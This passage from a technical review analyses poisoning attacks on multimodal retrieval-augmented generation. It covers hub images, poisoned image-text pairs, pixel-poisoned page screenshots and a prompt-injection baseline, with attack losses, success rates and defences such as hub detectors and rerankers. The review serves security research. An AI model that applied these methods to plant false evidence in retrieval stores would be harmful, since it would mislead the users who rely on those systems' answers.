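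The drawback is that the operator must compare every new image with the whole bank. If the operator does this only occasionally, a new hub goes unchecked until the next update. The figures above assume a comparison every time an image is added. With a shortcut that is more than 100 times faster, the universal hub appeared in the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% with the full method.

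The later *Balance Act* (2023) adds a second bank, drawn from the stored items, to the query bank. Pan (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, argues that methods with only a query bank fall short because the bank and the stored items are distributed differently. *NeighborRetr* (2025) instead tries to keep useful hubs and penalise bad ones during training. All three address hubs that arise by accident, and a topic hub would probably be harder for them to handle, for the reason just given.

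On text collections, Li and colleagues found that the corrections they tried either failed to stop the attack or made the search less accurate. One correction kept 86% to 90% of the correct results, but malicious vectors still took at least 65% of the top-ten places. The best compromise cut their share to between 2% and 12% but kept only 59% to 77% of the correct results. Few operators would accept that loss of accuracy to protect against an attack they may never face.

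### Finding hubs in the store or at the door

A hub should be detectable because it is close to unusually many queries. Cisco's open-source scanner, which Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, relies on this. It runs thousands of sample queries against the store, counts how often each item is retrieved and how varied the queries are, and ranks items by suspicion. In each of two image collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, the ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all of them. However, the planted hubs were optimised vectors that did not come from actual images. The embedding of a real perturbed image does not fully reach the centre of the query embeddings, so it should stand out somewhat less.

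Topic hubs were harder to detect. When Habler and colleagues tested ten of them alongside fifteen harmless items that were popular with every kind of query, the top ten contained no topic hubs. Scanning with queries from the right topic found all ten, which helps an operator who knows which topics to worry about.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, move the check to when a document arrives. Their gate holds back a new item if it would enter the top ten for more than 0.07% of a fixed set of test queries. On text, it caught every universal hub and, at the main setting, every topic hub. It falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary documents and made each addition take 3% longer. Checking topic by topic added nothing, apparently because queries on different topics share a common direction, so a hub that is strong in one topic can also be detected from queries on others. This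 conflicts with Habler and colleagues, and Pathak and Sharma suggest that topic scans help only where a topic is isolated from the rest. They found one such topic, in a set of medical papers on COVID-19, where a hub could evade both kinds of check.

The MS COCO results suggest that both situations occur in image stores. In a collection of 5,000 images, an average image reaches the top ten for 0.2% of queries. The cluster hubs did so for 18.4% of captions outside their topic, so a gate would almost certainly catch them. The word hubs did so for only 0.7%, about three and a half times the average, while Pathak and Sharma set their limit at roughly seven times the average for their collection. By this rough comparison, a similar gate would let in many word hubs. Pathak and Sharma's gate also flagged 86% of natural hubs, so a similar one would stop many harmless items that someone would have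 to review.

The choice of test queries may matter more than the choice of statistic. Li and colleagues tried a detector that drew its test queries from the stored documents. On one collection, it cut the malicious share of the top ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had computed the centres from the documents, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had used public questions. Questions and documents occupy different regions of the embedding space, so in the second case the test queries were far from the planted vectors. Captions and images are even further apart in a shared embedding space, so a scan that queries a photo library with its own photographs would probably miss a hub aimed at typed questions.

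### Being returned without being believed

Zhang and colleagues measured what the search returned and left the effect on a generator to future work. An advertisement for running shoes, like image X in the pump example, can be retrieved for a question about a valve without giving a competent generator any reason to call the valve blue.

A single hub can fill only one place in the results, so how often it displaces the right photograph depends on k, the number of images retrieved. On MS COCO, the attack reduced the share of captions for which the right photograph ranked first from 48.4% to 10.9%, so a system that passes on a single image would lose most of its evidence. The share with the right photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

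Li and colleagues did test answers, in a text system where the malicious vectors dominated the search results. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on one set of questions and from 23.2 to 7.5 on the worst affected set. These drops are serious, but they do not show that the system gave an answer the attacker had chosen.

A universal hub is poorly suited to supplying false evidence, since no one picture holds a plausible false answer to 21,000 different questions. It could carry an instruction that applies whatever the user asks, but the attack would then be a prompt injection and would depend on the generator following the instruction. A topic hub is better suited to false evidence because its queries are related. If every question it attracts is about pump 4, a single doctored photograph of pump 4 could be relevant to most of them. The perturbation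 would then have to keep the doctored detail legible to the generator while also pulling the image towards the centroid.

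## Poisoned image-text pairs and the division of labour between picture and text

Many data stores keep each picture with some text, such as a product photograph with its description or an encyclopedia article with its illustration. This helps an attacker, because the picture can get the pair retrieved while the text states the false answer.

That is the usual account, and it fits some systems much better than others.

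### What the search compares and what the generator reads

Some systems compare the user's photograph with the stored pictures and use the stored text only later. Others combine the user's photograph and question and compare them with each stored picture and its text together. In others, the user types only a question, which the system compares with the stored pictures.

Suppose a technician photographs pump 4 and asks how much pressure it can take. The similarities below are invented, and the combined score is their simple average, though real systems combine them in various ways.

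| Entry | Stored photo vs user's photo | Stored text vs question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: genuine entry for pump 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B: genuine entry for pump 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C: false text with an unrelated photo | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| D: false text with a near-copy of the user's photo | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

If the attacker adds only C and k is 2, a search by photograph returns A and B, so the false text never reaches the generator. The combined search returns A and C, because C's closely matching text makes up for its wrong picture. Entry D comes first in both searches. Whether text-only poisoning works therefore depends heavily on the kind of search, and a result from one kind is weak evidence about another.

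Systems also differ in whether they pass the generator the retrieved entry's text, its picture, or both. If the generator receives only text, the picture can affect only whether its entry is retrieved.

### Copying or imitating the user's photograph

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the photograph and question a user will submit together. Their two attacks differ in the picture but use the same kind of text, which follows PoisonedRAG in joining the question to a passage that supports the wrong answer.

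In the dirty-label attack, the attacker stores the user's own photograph beside the false text. No picture could match the query better, and the attacker needs no access to the retriever. But the picture and the text may not agree, and a person who reads the entry might notice. In the clean-label attack, the attacker starts from a picture that fits the false text and perturbs it until its vector is close to that of the user's photograph. This requires access to the retriever, but the finished entry looks consistent.

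Liu and colleagues added five poisoned image-text pairs per question to two stores, one of 481,782 pairs and one of 335,135, and tested eight generators. The system gave the attacker's answer up to 98% of the time, with the highest rate on the larger store. They built that store from InfoSeek, a set of questions about photographed things that can't be answered without outside facts.

A copy of the query photograph will outrank nearly everything else, whether the store holds half a million entries or fifty million, so the attack depends mainly on whether the attacker can get the photograph in advance. That is plausible for a widely reused picture, such as a logo, a painting or a press photo, but implausible for a snapshot the technician took a minute ago. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same objection to most multimodal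 attacks, which are optimised for queries the attacker is assumed to have already seen.

### One pair for a whole class of photographs

An attacker who cannot get the query photograph may still know what kind of thing it will show. In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a single poisoned pair could control the answer to a target query, and then extended the effect to an entire class of queries. They report that the attack worked across several query datasets, retrievers and generators.

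The class version resembles the topic hubs of the previous section, except that the hub now comes with a text. *DSPrompt* (2026), a paper on defences, describes this attack and tests against it. For each class, the attacker takes 60 pictures from that class and finds the centre of their embeddings. The attacker then perturbs a picture of something else so that the embedding of the poisoned pair moves towards that centre. The text contains a description, the attacker's answer and the query.

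A stronger version of the attack minimises a sum of two distances:

(1 − β) ‖Φ(q) − Φ(d)‖² + β ‖Φ_img(I₀ + δ) − Φ_txt(T)‖²

Here d is the poisoned pair, made up of a starting picture I₀ with its perturbation δ, and a text T. Φ gives the vector of a whole query or pair, while Φ_img and Φ_txt give the vectors of a picture and a text on their own. In the class attack, the class centre replaces the single query q. The first term gets the pair retrieved.

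The second term counters a defence called RoCLIP. The original attack depends on the poisoned picture being paired with its false text, so RoCLIP replaces the text that arrived with a retrieved picture with whichever text in the store matches the picture best. This works well against the original attack, because the search still retrieves the poisoned picture but no longer returns the false answer with it. The second term pulls the picture's vector towards that of its own false text, so that the re-matching step chooses the false text again. The weight β sets the strength of this pull. Because a picture has only one vector, a large β presumably leaves it further from the class centre.

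*DSPrompt* reports that RoCLIP lowered the success rate of the strengthened attack by only 38.11%. The paper treats the attack as largely undefended, which seems fair, although a reduction of more than a third is still a real setback for the attacker.

A class attack also limits what the attacker can make the system answer. The version that *DSPrompt* tested makes the system reply "I don't know", which fits any question about any member of the class. A specific falsehood would have to be the same for every member. With a single pair, an attacker could tell everyone who photographs a certain species that it is safe to eat, but could not give each photographed building its own false construction date.

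### Getting a false text past a reranker

*Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks a system in which the stored pictures and text have separate jobs. The user submits a photograph and a question. An image encoder, Eva-CLIP, finds the five stored entries whose photographs look most similar. Each entry can hold many sections of text, so this step returns dozens of sections. A second model, the reranker, then scores each section against a vector that combines the user's photograph and question. The best section goes to a text-only language model, either Mistral-7B or an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which writes the answer without receiving any stored picture.

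The attacker therefore faces two contests, one between pictures and one between texts. Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the parameters of both the image encoder and the reranker, and the question, but not the user's photograph. To stand in for the photograph, the attacker collects pictures of the same kind of thing, groups their vectors into clusters and uses the cluster centres V_j as targets. The poisoned pictures start out as photographs from other categories, and the attacker perturbs each one to reduce

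L_image = −cos(E_v(P), V_j)

where P is the poisoned picture and E_v is the image encoder. The perturbation budget is 0.05, or about 13/255, somewhat more than the 8/255 that Shereen and colleagues allowed. Using several centres probably helps when pictures of one thing vary a lot, as photographs of an aircraft do when some show the whole plane and others only the tail.

For the text, a vision-language model writes a passage of about 50 words that supports the wrong answer. The attacker then optimises the passage's vector to reduce

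L_text = −cos(E_Q, E_P) + λ ‖E_P − E_P⁽⁰⁾‖²

E_Q is the combined vector of photograph and question that the reranker uses, E_P is the passage's vector, and E_P⁽⁰⁾ is the vector it started with. The first part helps the passage outrank genuine sections in the reranker. The second part keeps it from drifting away from its original meaning. Yu and colleagues say only that they update the words to follow the optimised vector. They don't explain how, and no simple rule turns a vector back into a sentence. A model also rewrites the passage until a test run produces the wrong answer or the attempts run out.

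Writing the text was the easy part. Each passage took fewer than three calls to the writing model on average, and the attack often succeeded even when only one attempt was allowed.

Both stores came from Wikipedia. One held about 2 million articles and was used for Encyclopedic-VQA, a set of questions about detailed properties of photographed things. The other held about 100,000 articles and was used for InfoSeek. With five poisoned entries per question, the system's answer contained the attacker's target for 87% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 83% of InfoSeek questions. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with new questions, for 2,000 targets in all.

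They describe the reranker as a safeguard, but it did not act as one in these results. With the reranker switched off, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on both datasets, so the reranker made no difference on InfoSeek and slightly helped the attacker on Encyclopedic-VQA. This is expected when the attacker has optimised the text against the same reranker.

Retrieving a longer list of candidates helped more. Five poisoned entries can fill a list of five, but when Yu and colleagues extended the list to 50, at least 45 entries had to be genuine, and the attack's success rate fell from 83% to 65%. The rate stayed that high because the false text only has to outrank every genuine section in the reranker, which is what the attacker wrote it to do.

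Passing more sections through the reranker made no difference because the language model reads only the top-ranked section, so it never receives genuine sections that could contradict a poisoned one. A generator that reads five sections might be harder to fool, since it could detect that one disagrees with the other four, but the experiments do not test this.

The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the question. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before the search, the success rates barely changed, at 83% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 85% on InfoSeek.

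### One false pair per question, or one useless pair for every question

The attacks described so far assume that the user submits a photograph. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead studies systems that answer typed questions from captioned pictures, using two question sets, MMQA and WebQA. These systems match the question against the stored pictures, rerank the candidates with a vision-language model, and give the remaining pictures and their captions to a generator. The paper introduces two attacks and varies what the attacker can access.

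The localized attack plants one false image-text pair for each targeted question. The attacker picks a wrong answer, has a language model write a caption that supports it, and has an image generator draw a matching picture. The black-box version uses this pair unchanged, so the attacker needs to know the question but not have access to any of the system's models. In the other version, the attacker has access to the retriever and perturbs the picture to move its vector towards the question's.

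With access to the retriever, the localized attack produced the attacker's answer for up to 56.8% of questions. The fully black-box version reached 46.4%. Both figures come from the same study, and the two attacks differ mainly in the perturbation, so the perturbation added roughly ten percentage points. Most of the attack's success came from an ordinary false picture and caption. This is worse news for operators than the 56.8% figure, because anyone with a text-to-image model can make such a pair.

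The globalized attack plants a single irrelevant pair, whose picture is a universal hub, meant to ruin the answers to all questions. In the weaker version, the attacker knows only the retriever. In the stronger version, the attacker also knows the reranker and the generator, and minimises one weighted loss across all three so that the search returns the picture, the reranker scores it as relevant, and the generator gives a useless reply.

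This stronger version reduced accuracy to 0% with one poisoned image-text pair, but only on WebQA, not MMQA, and only when the attacker knew every model in the system. The effect weakened when the reranker and the generator were different models.

Still, the hub experiments left open whether a universal hub can do anything once the search has returned it, and this result shows that it can if the attacker also controls how the generator responds. But the output is nonsense, so an attacker who wants to affect many queries cannot choose what the system will say.

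Ha and colleagues measured original recall, which is how often the genuine evidence remains after search and reranking, and poisoned recall, which is how often the attacker's pair does. If the system passes several items to the generator, an attack can raise poisoned recall without lowering original recall by much. A localized pair can sometimes sway the generator even when genuine evidence is retrieved alongside it. A globalized pair does better when it displaces the genuine evidence or influences the generator so strongly that the evidence no longer matters.

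### Comparing the results

The table gives the best result of each attack that has a comparable headline number.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Pairs added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, InfoSeek, 481,782 pairs | The user's photo and question | 5 per question | Attacker's answer up to 98% of the time |
| Yu and colleagues, Encyclopedic-VQA, 2 million articles | The question, the kind of photo, retriever and reranker | 5 per question | Attacker's answer 87% of the time |
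| Yu and colleagues, InfoSeek, 100,000 articles | The same | 5 per question | Attacker's answer 83% of the time |
| Ha and colleagues, localized, black-box | The question | 1 per question | Attacker's answer up to 46.4% of the time |
| Ha and colleagues, localized, retriever known | The question and the retriever | 1 per question | Attacker's answer up to 56.8% of the time |
| Ha and colleagues, globalized, WebQA | All three models | 1 in total | Accuracy falls to 0% |

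Most of these rows can't be compared directly. The two InfoSeek rows use different stores, searches and generators, and one attacker has the user's photograph while the other knows only what kind of thing it shows. The 98% and 83% figures therefore don't show that one method is better. The localized attacks look weaker than the others, but they use a fifth as many pairs and must get past a generator that receives the picture as well as the caption. The last row reports accuracy, where lower is better for the attacker, but accuracy doesn't show whether the system gave an answer the attacker had chosen.

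The two valid comparisons are each within a single study. Retriever access added ten points in the experiments of Ha and colleagues, and a longer candidate list took away 18 points in those of Yu and colleagues.

### Whether the picture matters

Yu and colleagues make the strongest claim about the picture's importance, that text-only attacks have a "100% failure rate" on multimodal systems. Most of their baselines failed almost every time. PoisonedRAG, which plants false texts without regard to pictures, succeeded for 2% of questions on Encyclopedic-VQA and 1% on InfoSeek. An attack that plants strings of random characters succeeded for 0% and 1%, respectively.

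One baseline contradicts the claim that text-only attacks fail completely. A prompt injection attack, which inserts an instruction to give the wrong answer, succeeded 63% of the time on Encyclopedic-VQA and 46% on InfoSeek. As with the other baselines, Yu and colleagues planted the malicious texts in the knowledge base, and they put the target question in each one to make it easier to retrieve. They report no retrieval figure for this attack and do not explain how a search that compares photographs retrieved a text without a matching photograph.

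The other baselines failed almost completely, as the design of the system would lead one to expect. The first stage compares photographs with photographs, so a text in an entry with no matching photograph should lose however well the attacker writes it, like entry C in the pump example under a search by photograph. Even if the planted instructions succeeded for some other reason, the finding would apply only to systems built this way. Yu and colleagues extend it to multimodal retrieval as a whole, which doesn't follow.

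Evidence from other systems goes against the general claim. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) tested an attack that planted one false caption per question and left the pictures unaltered. Every retriever tested returned the false captions more than 35% of the time on MMQA, and some returned them up to 90% of the time on WebQA.

Yu and colleagues did not test poisoned pictures alone either. They say that poisoning only the pictures also fails, citing a "naive" attack that scored zero on both datasets. That attack put the malicious pictures and texts in separate entries. It shows that the two must be in the same entry to work in this system, but it tests neither an image-only attack nor a plain false pair. An image-only attack could not have worked here anyway, since the language model does not read pictures.

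In a more telling test, Ha and colleagues kept the original picture and changed only its caption, making it false. The system retrieved this entry for 43.2% of questions but gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8%. The picture still matched the question about as well as before, so the attack failed mainly because the generator rarely followed the false caption. If every success required retrieval, the generator followed it in about one in nine of the cases where the entry was retrieved.

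The black-box localized attack, which adds a made-up picture to the made-up caption, succeeded 46.4% of the time. This is nearly ten times the rate without the made-up picture, probably because the generator uses the picture and discounts a caption that contradicts it. Here the picture helps at the generation stage by supporting the false caption. This reverses the usual division of labour, in which the picture gets the pair retrieved and the text misleads the generator.

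The picture alone can produce the attacker's answer. When Liang and colleagues passed only the picture to the generator, the attack succeeded end to end on 40% to 65% of questions, across five generators and two stores of 30,000 items. The successes included some questions the generator could answer correctly without retrieved evidence.

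## Page-screenshot stores, where one image must do both jobs

An attacker who poisons an image-text pair can put the false claim in the text, the image or both. A store of page screenshots holds only images, so the same image must both be retrieved and control the model's answer.

### Why operators index pages as pictures

Turning a PDF into searchable text takes several steps. Software extracts the words, using optical character recognition (OCR) when the page is a scan. Other models find the headings, tables and figures, a rule groups the text into passages, and in some systems a further model writes captions for the charts. *ColPali* (2024), which introduced the retriever of that name, found that improving these steps usually improved search much more than using a better text embedding model did. Indexing a screenshot of the page avoids all these steps. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024), in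 *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding*, add that extraction breaks up the layout, although an element's size and position can show its importance.

The gain is largest for pages that are mostly visual. When Ma and colleagues searched 50,714 presentation slides, their screenshot retriever, DSE, scored 75.3 on nDCG@10, which rewards placing the right items near the top of ten results and reaches 100 for a perfect ranking. The best OCR-based method scored 59.3. On 1.27 million Wikipedia pages, which are mostly plain text, DSE ranked a page containing the answer first for 46.2% of questions, compared with 50.6% for the best text method.

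Such comparisons may overstate the advantage. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) points out that ColPali's benchmark has clean, high-resolution pages and that its OCR baseline used Tesseract, which is not among the best OCR tools. *When Visually Rich Documents Meet Multi-Vector Retrieval for Region-level Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that page images led to better answers than extracted text with the same retriever, but its text came from Tesseract too.

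### One vector per page or one per patch

DSE condenses a whole page into one vector, and the search compares that vector with the question's by cosine similarity, as in the factory example. *GME* (2024) introduced a retriever, also called GME, that works the same way and was trained on many kinds of retrieval, including retrieval of page screenshots.

ColPali keeps far more. It divides the page into 1,024 patches and stores a vector of 128 numbers for each, plus six for a short fixed prompt, which takes 257.5 KB per page. The question also becomes several vectors, roughly one per word, and MaxSim adds up each word's best match on the page:

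MaxSim(q, d) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

where q_i is the vector of the question's i-th word and d_j is the vector of the page's j-th patch. On the benchmark, ColPali averaged 81.3 (on nDCG@5, the same measure over five results), while a version that averaged the patches into a single vector scored 58.8.

An invented example with very short vectors shows the difference. The question is "pump pressure", where "pump" has the vector (1, 0) and "pressure" has the vector (0, 1). Page A has one patch that shows the pump and another that gives the pressure. Page B has two patches, each loosely related to both words.

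| Question word | A, pump patch (0.96, 0.28) | A, pressure patch (0.28, 0.96) | B, one patch (0.8, 0.6) | B, other patch (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pump" (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "pressure" (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under MaxSim, page A scores 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92 and page B scores 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60. If the retriever averaged each page's patches into one vector, the two pages would tie, because both averages point in the same direction as the question's. If it kept every patch but scored each word by its average match instead of its best one, page B would score higher, 1.40 to 1.24. MaxSim puts page B at a disadvantage because, like a hub on a small scale, it is fairly close to everything but matches nothing exactly.

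### Rewriting a page to win the search

In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker with full access to DSE or ColPali could push a page up the rankings. They attacked only the search and did not measure what a generator would do with the page. They used Ma and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia screenshots and started from the 100 pages that ranked lowest overall for the test questions.

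Zhuang and colleagues compared three gradient methods for raising a page's similarity to a set of questions. Direct optimisation changes the page itself. Noise optimisation learns a separate pattern and adds it to the page, which makes the page look blurred. The margin method shrinks the page and changes only a border around it, so the content stays legible. None of the methods limits pixel changes to a small budget like the 8/255 that Shereen and colleagues used. A pixel could take any valid value, and Zhuang and colleagues controlled visibility by updating only the most influential pixels at each step or by narrowing the border.

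An attacker who knows the questions in advance always won. Zhuang and colleagues made ten groups of ten related questions and optimised each page for one group. The page ranked first for every question in its group, on both retrievers, in all 3,000 combinations of group, page and method. In a further test with one starting page, updating 0.5% to 1% of the pixels at each step was enough to reach the top five every time, as was a border covering 3% of the page. (The 1% may understate how much of the page changes, because the chosen pixels can differ at each of the 3,000 steps.)

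Fooling ColPali took even smaller changes than fooling DSE in this test. MaxSim may be the reason, though the study did not check. Ten related questions contain few distinct words, and under MaxSim a page needs only one well-matched patch for each word.

Questions the attacker had not seen were harder to target. Zhuang and colleagues optimised pages on the collection's training questions, then tested them on 3,610 new questions of the same kind. They did not limit how visible the changes could be, except that the margin method kept its border to 20%.

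| Retriever | Method | Poisoned page ranked first | Poisoned page in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | Direct | 11.8% | 41.9% |
| DSE | Noise | 11.4% | 41.0% |
| DSE | Margin | 10.8% | 40.0% |
| ColPali | Direct | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| ColPali | Noise | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| ColPali | Margin | 2.7% | 9.9% |

Ranking a single page in the top ten of 1.27 million for at least a quarter of all questions is a serious result, and Zhuang and colleagues report that it exceeds what equivalent attacks achieve on text retrievers. They explain that a text attacker has to swap whole words, whereas an image attacker can use gradients to adjust pixels directly. The successful attacks visibly altered the page, however, and when the researchers limited the changes enough to keep it looking normal, no method worked well on unseen questions.

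Zhuang and colleagues also tested the poisoned pages, without adapting them to the new questions, in ten other collections from the benchmark that came with ColPali. The direct method put one page in the top five for 69% of questions about scanned industry documents on DSE and 20% on ColPali. That collection holds only 500 pages, which makes the top five easier to reach. For French environmental reports, the figures were 1% and 0%. They conclude that ColPali is generally less susceptible than DSE and attribute this to its more complex matching.

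### One loss for two conditions

A page that wins the search and then gives the generator nothing to repeat is like image X in the pump example. Shereen and colleagues therefore optimised one page for both conditions. They started from a page that was irrelevant to every question and changed its pixels, within the 8/255 budget, to lower a joint objective:

L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

L_R is the retrieval term, L_G is the generation term, and the two λ values set their relative weight. The attacker divides a sample of questions into targeted ones, Q⁺, and untargeted ones, Q⁻. With I′ as the poisoned page, the terms are

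L_R = Σ_{q in Q⁻} S(q, I′) − Σ_{q in Q⁺} S(q, I′)

L_G = Σ_{q in Q⁺} CE(G(q, C), a⁺) + Σ_{q in Q⁻} CE(G(q, C), a⁻)

S is the retriever's similarity score (MaxSim for ColPali, cosine similarity for the others). G is the generator, and C is the set of pages it receives, including I′. The attacker's answer is a⁺ and the correct answer is a⁻. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when the generator is nearly certain to write the desired answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely.

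| Part of the loss | Effect of lowering it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to targeted questions (subtracted) | Moves the page towards those questions | Meets the retrieval condition |
| Similarity to untargeted questions (added) | Moves the page away from all other questions | Keeps the page out of searches where someone might notice it |
| CE of the attacker's answer | Makes that answer more likely | Meets the generation condition |
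| CE of the correct answer to untargeted questions | Keeps normal answers normal | Hides the attack if the search returns the page by accident |

If the attacker expects the system to retrieve several pages, C also contains random pages from the attacker's sample to stand in for the other results. Most experiments assumed that the system retrieves one page, so C contained only I′. When the attacker targets every question, Q⁻ is empty and both sums over untargeted questions are zero.

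At each of 250 steps, the attacker moves each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted sum of the two terms. If lowering the two terms requires opposite changes to a pixel, the pixel moves in the direction that lowers the term it affects more after weighting, and the other term increases.

In an invented example, an attacker targets one question. The genuine page scores 0.34 for that question, and the poisoned page currently scores 0.30. The generator would write the attacker's answer with probability 0.40. The example omits the untargeted sums, and the cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

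| State | Similarity | Probability of attacker's answer | Loss with λ_R = 2, λ_G = 1 | Loss with λ_R = 8, λ_G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −1.48 |
| Update that favours retrieval | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 | −1.77 |
| Update that favours generation | 0.26 | 0.60 | −0.01 | −1.57 |

With the weights of 2 and 1 that Shereen and colleagues used, only the update that favours generation lowers the loss. That update also leaves the poisoned page further behind the genuine one, so the attack becomes less effective even though its loss falls. The update that favours retrieval would put the poisoned page first, but it raises the loss. With a retrieval weight of 8, both updates lower the loss, and the one that favours retrieval lowers it more.

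The mismatch arises because retrieval depends on a threshold. Raising the image's score from 0.26 to 0.30 doesn't get it retrieved, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.36 does, but the loss rewards every increase at the same rate and doesn't include the genuine page's score. The weights also can't have the same effect for every retriever, since a cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while MaxSim adds up one score per word and grows with the length of the question. Shereen and colleagues list one pair of weights for all their experiments.

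### What the white-box attack achieved

The table shows the white-box results on a collection of 1,000 pages about AI. Shereen and colleagues attacked three retrievers, ColPali, GME and CLIP-L (a large version of CLIP), each with three small generators. Each range covers the results for those generators. The last column gives the answer's average similarity to the attacker's target when the generator receives only the poisoned page, whether or not the search would have returned it.

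| Target | Retriever | Ranked first | In the top five | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | CLIP-L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| | ColPali | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| | GME | 0.60 to 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Two unrelated questions, each with its own false answer | CLIP-L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| | ColPali | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.66 |
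| | GME | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Five related questions, one answer for all | CLIP-L | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| | ColPali | 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.56 to 0.72 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| | GME | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Every question, one answer for all | CLIP-L | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| | ColPali | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
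| | GME | 0.00 | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The one-question rows come from a single question and five starting pages, so each page counts for 0.20 and the gap between 0.60 on ColPali and 0.80 on GME is one page. On a second collection of 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports, all three retrievers ranked the poisoned page first every time. These results seem enough to conclude that a white-box attacker can usually get one page retrieved for one known question, but not to rank ColPali against GME.

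When the attack targets one question, the answer similarities also need a baseline, because the attacker's false answer concerns the same subject as the true one and even a normal answer resembles it somewhat. Pages that Shereen and colleagues prepared on other models, which did not transfer, still scored about 0.46, so ColPali's lowest figure, 0.55, is barely above failure. When the attack covers five related questions or every question, the target is a fixed refusal to reply, which resembles no normal answer, so the baseline is about zero.

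The trade-off between the two terms affects the answers. With the same generator, InternVL3-2B, and the same budget, the one-question attack reached a similarity of 1.00 when the retriever was CLIP-L but 0.55 when it was ColPali. Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimisation failing to balance the two objectives.

The untargeted sums also seem to make the attack less effective. On ColPali, the answers' similarity to the refusal averaged 0.44 to 0.97, depending on the generator, when the attacker wanted the refusal for every question, but only −0.02 to 0.46 when the page had to produce the refusal for five questions and correct answers for the rest. A page that always has the same effect is easier to make than one whose effect depends on the question. The sums also only partly limited the attack to the chosen questions. The search never returned a targeted page for an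 unrelated question, but some pages made for five questions caused the refusal on other questions when the generator received them anyway.

In a separate test, Shereen and colleagues ran the complete system on one question, passing only the top-ranked page to the generator SmolVLM. The answer's similarity to the attacker's target averaged 1.00 with CLIP-L, 0.56 with GME and −0.11 with ColPali. The reported similarity for the universal attack on ColPali is 0.98, which cannot be right if the search never returned the page. The retrieval figure of zero is probably more reliable, because it recurs with all three generators.

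CLIP-L is also a weak choice for searching pages. Before any attack, it ranked the right page first for 21% of questions in the AI collection, compared with 58% for GME and 67% for ColPali. Shereen and colleagues included it because it is very widely used, not because it was trained on documents. The near-perfect universal attack therefore applies to a retriever that operators of page stores have good reason to avoid.

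### Whether ColPali and GME are robust

Shereen and colleagues attribute the universal results to the gap between text and image embeddings in CLIP. For each retriever, they mapped 100 questions and their pages in two dimensions. In CLIP-L's map, the questions form one cluster and the pages another, so a perturbed page that crosses the gap can beat every genuine page, as with the ImageBind hubs. In the maps for ColPali and GME, questions and pages mix, so each question has its own page close by and no single spot is near all the questions.

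This account is plausible and agrees with the earlier finding that hubs did much worse when photographs served as queries for other photographs. But the evidence is thin. It consists of maps that reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, for only three retrievers. The one that failed also differs from the others in size and training.

Their ablation on ColPali tests a different explanation, the scoring rule. They replaced MaxSim with three alternatives and repeated the universal attack.

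| Scoring rule | Share of questions for which the poisoned page ranked first |
|---|---|
| MaxSim, the original rule | 0.00 |
| Average match for each word instead of the best | 0.25 |
| Softmax in place of the maximum | 0.15 |
| Cosine similarity of the averaged vectors | 0.05 |

The average-match rule is the one under which page B won in the two-word example. So MaxSim does contribute to ColPali's resistance, as Shereen and colleagues conclude, but it can't be the whole cause. Even the weakest rule left the attack far below the 0.90 or more it reached on CLIP-L. GME has one vector per page and no MaxSim, and the universal attack never put a page first there either. (The figures are also coarse. The attack's test set for this collection held 20 questions, so 0.05 is a single question.)

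These results do not show lasting robustness. The attack failed at a budget of 8/255, which Shereen and colleagues chose because it was enough against CLIP-L. They report no test of a larger budget on ColPali or GME. On their second collection, the universal page ranked first on ColPali for 4% to 5% of questions, so the 0% result does not hold for every collection.

The pixel-poisoning study is stronger evidence against it. On the same collection of AI pages, a page that Zhuang and colleagues optimised on Wikipedia questions entered ColPali's top five for 12% of questions, about twice the rate Shereen and colleagues got by optimising on the collection's own questions. With 100 such pages, the rate rose to 30%. The gap is wider for related questions. Using ten known questions, Zhuang and colleagues got first place every time, while Shereen and colleagues got 12% to 20% using five, in a store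 less than a thousandth of the size.

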